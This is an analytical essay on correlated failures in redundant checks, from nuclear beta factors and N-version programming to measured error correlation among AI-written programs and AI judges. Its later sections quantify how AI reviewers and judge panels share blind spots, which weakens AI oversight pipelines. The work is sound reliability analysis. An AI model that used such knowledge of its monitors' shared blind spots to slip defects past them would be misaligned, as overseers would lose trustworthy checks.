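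| Cause of the failure | α_2 for motor-driven pumps failing to start |
|---|---|
| All causes | 1.07% |
| Design | 1.52% |
| Human action | 1.94% |
| Environment | 3.47% |

Three of the five cause groups are above the overall figure, and the other two, faults inside the component and "other", are below it. This pattern is plausible, since a worn bearing affects one pump while a flood or a wrong maintenance procedure can affect both. An analyst who knows that the environment caused a failure would be too optimistic by a factor of three if they used the average. The NRC investigated this cause-by-cause version, the causal alpha factor model, after the industry complained that the standard parameters included causes irrelevant to the event under review.

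Alpha factors also vary with the type of component. Compared with the general prior, their means are about 40–70% lower for pumps and generators, 20–100% higher for valves, and two to three times higher for strainers, which filter debris out of water. A beta borrowed from another kind of equipment can be several times too high or too low, even within one well-documented industry. Ma and colleagues plan to use priors specific to each component type in the next update of the standard parameters. They consider these less uncertain than the causal parameters, which mix data from dissimilar components and depend on cause categories that often don't match the problem under review.

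The data are also becoming sparser. The US database has 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 but only 13 for 2017–2020. Complete common-cause failures, in which the whole group failed, fell from 25 to 2. Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become harder and think it may need a new method. Alpha factors would stay the same if single failures had fallen just as fast, so the decline doesn't show that redundant parts have become more independent.

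The high miss rates of AI checks also make common-cause failures harder to distinguish from coincidences. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 demands, both will fail by coincidence only once in a million, so a double failure is strong evidence of a shared cause. But if five independent checks each miss 10% of serious defects, exactly two will miss the same defect about 73 times in 1,000 by chance. A team that counted each of these coincidences as a common-cause event would calculate an α_2 of about 18%, even though the checks are independent. The team has to trace the causes of the misses, or at least subtract the coincidences expected by chance.

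Collecting enough data is also harder when the checks keep changing. The current nuclear estimates use failures from 2006 to 2020, but a software team may replace its reviewing model within months. The new model may miss different defects, so failure counts from the old pipeline may no longer apply.

### The checklist in IEC 61508-6

When there are too few failure records to estimate beta, an engineer can score the system's design instead. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, gives a method for this in Annex D of Part 6. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) describes the method as 37 questions covering eight defence measures, including physical separation, diversity of equipment, staff training and control of the environment. Each answer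 can earn points, and the engineer looks up the total in a table to find beta, with more points giving a lower value.

In the 2010 edition, the table gives a beta between 0.5% and 5% for logic units, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. If each check misses 10% of serious defects, the floor βQ is between 0.05% and 1%. The five-check example uses a beta of 10%, the highest value in the table. The lowest value still gives a floor 50 times the miss rate of five independent checks.

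The table has only four bands, and beta changes by a factor of 2 or 2.5 from one to the next. Two engineers whose scores differ by a few points near a boundary can therefore get values of beta that differ by that factor. Govardhan Rao's main criticism is that the questions reflect the technology from when the standard was written. The method lets engineers estimate beta without detailed failure data for each system, but the estimates are often conservative, which can lead companies to add safety features they don't need.

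The standard emphasises defences in the design, but Govardhan Rao found from historical safety data that operational factors were the main contributors to common-cause failures on railways. A system could therefore earn most of its points for good design and remain exposed to mistakes in operation. The values are often conservative overall, but they could still be too low for a badly run installation.

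The main difficulty in applying the annex to AI checks is that it covers only hardware failures. IEC (2010) describes it as a method for "hardware-related common cause failures", and its title has the same limit. The catalogue summary for the draft of the next edition, IEC (2025), still refers to hardware-related failures. The annex is also informative, which means it offers guidance rather than requirements.

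An engineer could reasonably use the checklist for the computers that run a reviewing model. It might give two servers in separate buildings with separate power supplies a beta of 1%, meaning that 1% of a server's failures would also stop the other. But if both servers run the same model, they will tend to overlook the same invoice bug, however far apart they are. For these misses, beta could be close to 100%, reduced only by random variation in the model's answers. Using the servers' 1% as the beta for missed defects would give the five checks an unsupported floor of 0.1%.

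IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures from systematic failures, and SINTEF's *Use of the PDS Method for Railway Applications* largely follows this division. A systematic failure recurs whenever the same conditions do. A mistake in the specification and a model's tendency to overlook a certain kind of bug are both systematic, and adding redundant hardware does not prevent them.

A team could write a checklist for AI checks, with questions about training data, prompts and shared documents. Govardhan Rao proposes something similar for railways, with new questions and a scoring system that engineers can extend. But converting the scores to beta would require comparing them with joint misses in real pipelines. Until someone does that, a score of 70 might correspond to a beta of 2% or 60%. The checklist would still help a team compare two designs, or notice a shared cause to model explicitly.

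### One beta for five different checks

The beta-factor model treats every shared failure as complete, and the nuclear records suggest that this often makes a single beta too pessimistic for a large group. Of the 405 common-cause events in the US database from 1997 to 2020, only 69, about 17%, were complete failures. The Norwegian research organisation SINTEF describes a method called PDS that keeps beta but multiplies it by a configuration factor, which depends on how many barriers there are and how many must work. If the factor for five barriers were 0.2, for example, a floor of 1% would fall to 0.2%.

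The way analysts group components can also exaggerate the risk. The NRC warns that uncertainties in common-cause modelling can in some cases lead to overestimates, and it names grouping as one of two areas that need revised guidance or changes to its plant models. The other is shared failure across separate reactor units. The current parameters come from failures within single units, and Ma and colleagues note a concern that they are too conservative when applied across units, where the coupling is probably weaker. In a checking pipeline, putting the human reviewer in the same group as four automated checks could similarly overestimate the risk.

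A single beta can also underestimate joint failures in part of a group. Suppose the AI-written tests and the same-family reviewing model share half of their misses, and the other three checks are independent of them and of one another. The pair lets through 5.25% of serious defects, and all five checks let through about one in 19,000. A single beta of 10% gives 1% for all five, which is far too high, but 1.8% for the pair alone, about a third of the true figure. If managers later made the other three checks advisory, the same beta would go from greatly overestimating the share of defects let through to underestimating it.

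The formula also doesn't specify which Q to multiply by beta when the checks have different miss rates, for example when the tests miss 10% of serious defects and the human misses 2%. The shared part can't exceed the lowest miss rate in the group, because a cause that makes every check fail also makes the best one fail.

A better approach is to use several groups. The analyst could give the tests and the same-family model a shared part of 5%, and add a much smaller part, say 0.1%, for causes that defeat all five checks. The result is then about 0.105%, and those causes account for 95% of it. The analyst therefore most needs to know how often a defect gets past even the least similar checks. This can happen without any shared component if the defect is hard for all of them to detect.

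## Why separately built checks miss the same cases

Some defects are hard for anyone to find. The invoice fault, for example, might be visible only to someone who reads two distant files together and knows that some customers share an account. All five checks could miss it even if they share no cause of failure that an analyst could add to the fault tree.

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming. Several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, the versions all run on the same inputs, and a voter adopts the majority's output. Advocates expected the versions to fail independently because the teams worked separately. Some concluded that each version could be less reliable than a program running alone would need to be, because the other versions would outvote it when it failed.

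### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately developed programs do not generally fail independently. They modelled the population of all programs that developers might write to a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the share of that population that fails on input x. They called θ the "intensity of coincident errors", but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, use the more intuitive name "difficulty function". In a checking pipeline, each input is a serious defect, and θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen check misses defect x.

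The model has two random steps. Inputs arrive with the frequencies they have in real use, and each version is a separate random draw from the population, which represents teams that have no contact. For any one input, the versions do fail independently. If 30% of possible programs fail on an input, two separately drawn versions both fail on it with a probability of 9%. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability of a joint failure is an average over all inputs:

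P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(two versions both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

P(n versions all fail) = E[θⁿ]

Here E is the average over inputs, weighted by how often they arise, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Multiplying the two failure rates gives (E[θ])², which leaves out the variance. Since a variance is never negative, the product is never too high on average, and it is correct only if the variance is zero. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the variance is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can arise, so assuming independence means assuming that every input is equally hard.

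Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%. Neither coin affects the other. A tail from the first coin makes it more likely that the 60% condition applies, and so makes a second tail more likely too. In the same way, a miss by one check is evidence that the defect is a hard one. The probability that a second check also misses it is

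P(second misses | first misses) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

These results are averages over all the versions that developers might produce. A particular pair of programs can do better or worse than the average, and two that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. A team usually can't work out θ for a new project, because it would need many separately written programs to see what share of them fail on each input. The team can still use the model to understand why failures coincide, but it has to measure the rate for its own programs.

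### Five checks and the hardest tenth of defects

Suppose one tenth of serious defects are much harder to find than the rest. Each of the five checks misses 90% of these and about 1.1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.011 is about 0.1. The probability that all five miss is

E[θ⁵] = 0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.011⁵ ≈ 0.059

So 5.9% of serious defects pass all five checks, compared with 0.001% if the checks were independent. Nearly all of these are hard defects. The table shows how the result changes with the gap between hard and easy defects when each check still misses 10% overall.

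| Miss rate on the hardest tenth | Miss rate on the rest | Two checks both miss | All five miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30% | 7.8% | 1.4% | about 1 in 4,070 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 2.8% | about 1 in 320 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 8.1% | about 1 in 17 |

The second row is the most likely to mislead a team. Two checks miss the same defect in 1.4% of cases, close enough to the expected 1% that a small trial might not detect the difference. For all five checks, the same variation in difficulty makes a joint miss about 25 times as likely.

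In the last row, a second check misses 81% of the defects that the first one missed. Each further check removes only about a tenth of what remains, so it would take 88 such checks to reach the miss rate of one in 100,000 that five independent checks would achieve. No single beta factor fits both two checks and five, because it would have to be about 81% for two and 59% for five.

Improving the checks on easy defects barely reduces the share of defects that pass all five. If a team eliminated every miss among the easier nine tenths, each check's miss rate would fall from 10% to 9%, but 5.9% of defects would still pass every check. A team could easily end up with this result by tuning every check on the same collection of known bugs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses a trade-off of this kind for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable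 but may also leave the versions less diverse.

Shared misses weaken majority voting more than blocking. With the figures in the last row, a majority vote among the five checks lets through 9.9% of serious defects, hardly better than a single check. When more than half of all possible judges would miss a defect, a larger panel voting by majority is more likely to miss it. If 60% would miss it, a single randomly chosen judge passes it 60% of the time, and a majority of five passes it 68% of the time. If any one of the five can block the change, the defect gets through only 8% of the time.

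Joint failures can matter even when no input is particularly hard. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, nearly 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the assumed variation in difficulty, it takes 17 versions to reach the same reliability.

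### When different methods help

The calculation so far gives every check the same difficulty function, which is unfair to a pipeline that combines a static analyser with a human. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers produce by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and for methods A and B the probability of a joint failure becomes

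P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance replaces the variance, and it is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two different methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all serious defects are familiar coding errors and the other half are mistakes in business logic. The analyser misses 2% of the coding errors and 18% of the logic mistakes, while the human misses 18% of the coding errors and 2% of the logic mistakes. Each misses 10% overall, but they both miss only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of each type, about a third of the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Two separate checks with the analyser's miss rates would both miss 1.64% of all serious defects.

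The covariance is negative only if the defects that are hard for one check are easier than average for the other. This is harder to achieve with five checks, because the joint miss rate for each defect is the product of five miss rates. The overall joint miss rate will be very low only if every common kind of defect has at least one check that rarely misses it, or several that are fairly good at finding it. A defect that depends on a business rule nobody wrote down may be hard for all five checks, however different their methods are.

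Showing that the covariance is negative is also difficult. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment, described below, and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues consider the negative case rather contrived. It also required 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, and they don't expect anyone to have such data outside an experiment. A team that could establish a negative covariance could use the product of the two miss rates as a conservative estimate of how often both checks miss the same case, but naming two different methods isn't enough to justify that estimate.

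Using two different methods usually helps even when their covariance is positive, because the covariance can't exceed the average of the two methods' variances. If the methods are otherwise equally good, a mixed pair should therefore do at least as well on average as a pair built by one method. Littlewood and Miller also showed that a row of barriers works best when the available methods are spread evenly across it. With five barriers and three equally good methods, for example, using two methods twice and the third once is better than using one method three times and the others once each.

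Diversity doesn't make up for a poor check, however. A reviewer who misses 40% of every kind of defect fails independently of the analyser, since no defect is harder than another for that reviewer. The pair still lets through 4% of defects, more than twice the 1.64% for two checks with the analyser's profile. Littlewood and colleagues add that diversity doesn't always help under voting. In some constructed cases, a two-out-of-three vote among programs written by different methods does worse than a vote among programs written by one method.

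### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any reference books but not discuss the project with one another.

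Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Each run produced 241 values, and a difference in any of them counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs and rejected the hypothesis of independence with 99% confidence. The gap is much larger for bigger groups, as the difficulty model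 would suggest. At least three programs failed together on 704 inputs, while the individual rates predict fewer than one such input. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a California program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every fault common to several programs had occurred at both universities, so a shared classroom can't have been the main explanation.

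They found 45 faults in total, and about half of these involved two or more programs. The faults found in only one program included ordinary slips, such as using the wrong array index. The shared ones were generally more obscure. For example, a programmer can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student overlooked one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

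Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times, so a shared mistake doesn't always produce many shared failures. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors could cause correlated failures, because certain special cases are difficult in several parts of the solution. A team that only looks for identical bugs, or for reviewers who make identical mistakes, would miss these joint failures.

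Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for the high share of common faults. Some parts of the problem may be harder, so different people get them wrong. Compilers and tests may also be better at catching one-off slips than misconceptions that programmers share, so the shared misconceptions remain. Both could be true, and the second would mean that the faults left after testing are more alike than the ones programmers originally made.

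Redundancy still helped on average. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average three-program majority vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one. Some three-program systems were less reliable than some single programs, so the average improvement did not guarantee that a particular combination would do better.

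### The objections and the reply

The most persistent critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), which quotes each objection before responding to it.

The critics argued that the programs were poor because the process was casual, the programmers were students, and there was too little testing. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA experiments also used students. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an experiment by Kelly, although his inputs may have been deliberately difficult. The students also did their own testing in addition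 to the 200 acceptance tests. A separate study by Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures, possibly because the people who write the tests overlook the same cases as the programmers.

The published results of a UCLA experiment with six programs did not include a test of whether the programs failed independently. The outcome had apparently been different, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the programmers removed before acceptance, but a count of identical faults can't replace such a test. Knight and Leveson also noted that testing after acceptance found five faults, including one identical pair, a much higher proportion than before.

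Avizienis and Lyu considered Knight and Leveson's task too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long and theirs was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were small by industrial standards, and that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left less room for different designs. Their reply is stronger on diversity than on size, because programs of a few hundred lines can't show how often versions of a large system fail together. Knight and Leveson had also written that their result might not extend to other applications.

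Joseph objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. He argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if a majority of programs produce similar wrong outputs, whereas they also counted cases in which the majority failed in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it can't produce an answer when it needs one. This disagreement hardly matters for a row of checks, because checks that miss a defect for different reasons still all give the same wrong answer and let the defect through.

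The best evidence against the critics comes from a NASA experiment with 20 programs. The programmers followed a method closely related to the one used in the UCLA experiment, and Kelly was part of the team that analysed the results. The team again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Redundancy still reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% for a single program to 0.02% for three. The two experiments make it hard to maintain that good practice alone produces independent failures, but they provide no standard multiplier for other projects.

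The role of the specification is less certain. Knight and Leveson had refined theirs after an earlier experiment and did not blame it for any of the common faults, but all 27 students worked from the same document. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect that a shared specification causes common mistakes, but there is no known published study that tests this. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) also started from Knight and Leveson's specification when they repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students.

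## Measured dependence between AI-generated programs and between AI judges

Ron and colleagues gave the missile-launch specification from the 1986 experiment to five coding agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The systems ran 23 language models in total, and each model tried to write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no usable program or crashed immediately.

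The 48 programs then ran on the same one million random inputs, and 27 of the programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates.

### One geometric mistake in 18 programs

Nearly all of these joint failures come from a single mistake. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a faulty program reports that they don't.

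The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Using a different agent system did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of failing programs, 87 of 158 pairs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system. Codex was the exception, as none of its 11 admitted programs failed.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for a smaller group of failures, where the specification leaves open how to measure an angle. It fits the circle mistake less well, because the requirement that three points fit inside a circle is clear, but it is easy to use the wrong formula to check it. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (Thomas, 2026), a mailing list post about another multi-version project, the software safety specialist Martyn Thomas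 recalls the explanation that people taught in much the same way make the same oversights, and suggests that language models may have a similar weakness.

### What voting gained, and the effect of one bad program

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures was 387 for a single program and 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Every group with at least two of the 18 faulty programs failed on the same 419 inputs, the most for any group, and nearly every other group never failed.

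The drop from 387 to 131 depends heavily on one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined. Without it, the mean falls only from about 173 to 123, or 29% instead of 66%. A program with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, so a repeat of the experiment might well exclude it. It also makes the programs look more independent than they are, because it raises the number of joint failures expected if they were independent. Without it, the expected number drops to about 31, while at least 419 joint failures remain.

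Voting helped the human-written programs from 1986 far more, cutting mean failures from about 700 to about 40. The two experiments used different reference programs, and each agent configuration wrote only one program per language, so the exact ratio would probably change if the experiments were repeated.

A system could also compare the three outputs and stop whenever they differ, which corresponds to a row of barriers. An error then goes unnoticed only if all three programs are wrong in the same way. Only 816 of the groups (4.7%) consist entirely of programs from the faulty 18. On average, about 20 failures per million inputs would go unnoticed, compared with 131 under voting. Stopping to get help is usually possible in a code review pipeline, though it may not be in a missile system.

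### Twelve models and 224 problems

Results from one specification with one tempting mistake may not generalize. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 40.8% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest.

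They call a program or a group reliable on a problem if it passes every test. The average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. To judge the improvement, they compared it with the improvement that independent failures would have produced:

redundancy effectiveness = actual gain / gain expected under independence

For five programs this was 0.44. If the programs had failed independently, voting would therefore have raised reliability to roughly 0.95, but it achieved less than half that gain. The table shows how the result depends on what the programs have in common.

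| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Asking the same model again is the least effective form of redundancy, and asking it for an unconventional solution hardly helps. Some pairs of models do much better than average. For example, groups of five drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.69. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The best mixture, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. A team with money for five programs should first check whether one model is clearly better than the others.

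The calculation of what to expect under independence assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard. Some of the shared failures therefore reflect hard tests, as the difficulty function would predict, and need not come from similarities between the models. This changes the explanation for the shared failures but not the size of the gain from voting, because shared failures undermine a vote equally whether they come from hard tests or shared habits.

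Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same fault. They used overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, and ignored how the values were laid out. These programs might well fail together on other inputs, so counting joint failures on a particular set of tests can understate how much the programs have in common.

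### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

AI judges are closer to the checks in the five-check example, because they assess someone else's work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

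To measure how far two judges err on the same items, Kohli used the correlation between their records of right and wrong answers, called phi:

phi = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' error rates. Phi is 0 if joint errors are as common as independence predicts, and 1 if the judges err on exactly the same items. If two checks each miss 10% of serious defects and their phi is 0.39, 4.5% of serious defects get past both, compared with the 1% that independence predicts.

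The mean phi over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of votes with a formula that Leslie Kish developed for survey sampling. Record each judge's answer to an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose every judge's record has the same variance, σ². The variance of the average of n judges is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². Each covariance is phi × σ², so

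variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × phi) / n

The average of m independent judges has a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × phi)

With nine judges and a phi of 0.391, m is 9/4.13, or about 2.2, so the average of the nine judges varies as much from item to item as the average of 2.2 independent judges. As n grows, m approaches 1/phi, so no panel with this level of correlation reaches 2.6 effective votes. The first five judges already provide about 2.0.

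The formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation. The actual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that doesn't need this assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers made little difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised phi to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

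Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The mean phi was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. This suggests that choosing the second reviewing model from another family would not help much in the five-check example. A team would do better to measure phi for the models it is considering.

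### The probability that all nine are wrong

The effective number of votes describes the spread of an average. It doesn't give the probability that every judge is wrong, which is what matters for a row of barriers. Raising the nine judges' mean error rate of 32.5% to the power of 2.2, as if there were 2.2 independent judges, gives about 86 joint errors in 1,000 items, but the true number was 51.

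If the nine judges erred independently, their error rates of 28.2% to 35.6% would produce 0.04 joint errors in 1,000 items. The actual figure is about 1,300 times higher. In 29 of the 51 joint errors, all nine judges gave the same wrong answer, so someone who saw only the votes would have found complete agreement.

Phi doesn't determine how often all the checks miss the same defect either, because it describes only pairs. Five checks with 10% miss rates and a phi of 0.39 between each pair might never all miss the same defect, or might all miss as many as 4.5% of defects. To get a single figure, an analyst has to make an assumption about how difficulty varies between defects.

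Eckhardt and Lee's model fits Kohli's data closely if difficulty is assumed to follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Setting the distribution's mean to the judges' average error rate and its spread to match the measured phi leaves no other parameters to adjust. The model then predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on 47 items and all nine right on 288. The actual numbers were 51 and 290.

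If five checks each miss 10% of serious defects and have the same phi as the judges of sentence pairs, this model predicts that 1.4% of serious defects pass all five, about 1,400 times the rate expected if the checks were independent. The figure is an illustration, since nobody has shown that code reviewers have that phi or that the beta distribution fits their hardest cases.

### Ambiguous items

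Some of Kohli's sentence pairs have no clear answer. If 40 people choose one label and 35 choose another, nine AI judges that all choose the second have arguably made no mistake. In 22 of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, no label had the support of half the human annotators. The annotators also disagreed more about most of the 51 than about a typical pair, and only five of the 51 came from the third of the sample with the least disagreement.

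Ambiguity therefore accounts for a good part of the figure, but the 29 cases left after excluding the doubtful ones are still more than 700 times the number expected from multiplication. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which is better than 2.18 but still far below nine. Kohli also ran the judges on RewardBench, where they choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance. The panel had only 1.99 effective votes on that test.

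Kohli also argues that shared difficulty explains little of the correlation. When he shuffled the judges' errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the mean phi fell to 0.06. This shows that human disagreement is a poor guide to what the models find hard, since an item can be easy for people and hard for almost every model. The result doesn't count against the difficulty function, which measures how often the checks themselves fail.

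That possibility gives some support to keeping a human among the five checks. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence tasks, about twice as many as the models. The estimate is somewhat too favorable to humans, because it draws labels at random from the pooled human answers, which removes individual annotators' habits, and because the same answers define what is correct. It also covers only all-human panels, and Kohli gives no phi between a human and a model.

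### A correlated panel that beat every member

A panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than its best judge. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to check product data at Amazon. Each judge decided whether a product description supported a stated attribute, such as the colour silver, contradicted it or left it open. Seven models with three prompts each made 21 judges, which assessed 12,726 products. Their mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges had about 2.6 effective votes. The majority vote was right about 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

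The table sets this result beside Kohli's. The first three tasks are sets of sentence problems.

| Task | Mean phi | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (Kohli) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (Kohli) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (Kohli) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Product data (Scarinci and colleagues) | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |

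The correlations are similar, so they can't explain why only the last panel clearly beat its best member. The way Scarinci and colleagues set their reference answers may be part of the reason. A program had generated each product with an intended label. If the majority of judges agreed with that label, as it did for 88.9% of products, the team accepted it without human review. An expert decided the rest. When the program and the panel made the same mistake, the panel received credit for a wrong answer, and any judge who disagreed was marked wrong.

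In the team's own audit, an expert checked 400 of the accepted labels. The results imply that about 2.1% of all products have a wrong label that the panel endorsed, which would put the panel's true accuracy at about 93.1%. If the best judge was right on half of these products and agreed with the panel on the other half, its accuracy would stay at 92.1%, and the panel's lead would shrink from three points to one. The lead would disappear only if the best judge was right on about three quarters of them. That seems unlikely, so the panel was probably more accurate than the best judge, though by less than the published figures suggest.

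In both studies, the panel was right more often than its average member. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on the main task, and the judges of product data averaged 88.0%. Voting is therefore reasonable for a team that can't tell which judge is best, but it is a poor choice if one judge is much better than the rest. For example, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, and the best model scored 90.5%.

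At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of those legal questions, and all 15 were wrong on the other 1.6%. If the models had erred independently, each on half the questions, all 15 would have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000. The 98.4% doesn't show how accurate a team could be in practice, because nobody knows in advance which model to believe.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

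If models grow more alike as they improve, a pipeline could lose diversity each time a team upgrades one of its checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

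*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend using a different measure, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces and accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. Kohli found something similar on a small scale. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families left 1.93 effective votes, compared with an average of 2.09 for sets of seven drawn from all nine judges.

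These measures don't translate directly into the risk that a defect passes two checks. Kim and colleagues measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A reviewer that can only approve or object can miss a defect only by approving it, so any two such reviewers agree 100% of the time by this measure. The risk of using them together depends on how often both are wrong. Two better models might choose the same answer more often when both are wrong and still let fewer defects through together, because each makes fewer errors.

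Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in generated code, where stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models. For each pair of programs, they counted the tests that both failed, subtracted the number expected by chance and divided by the standard deviation. The maximum score is lower when one program fails far more tests than the other. If one program fails one of ten tests and the other fails five, the score can't exceed 1.0, even if the first program's only failure is shared. If both fail only the same one of the ten tests, they score 3.0. Strong models produce programs with fewer failures, so the formula may account for some of their low correlation with weak models.

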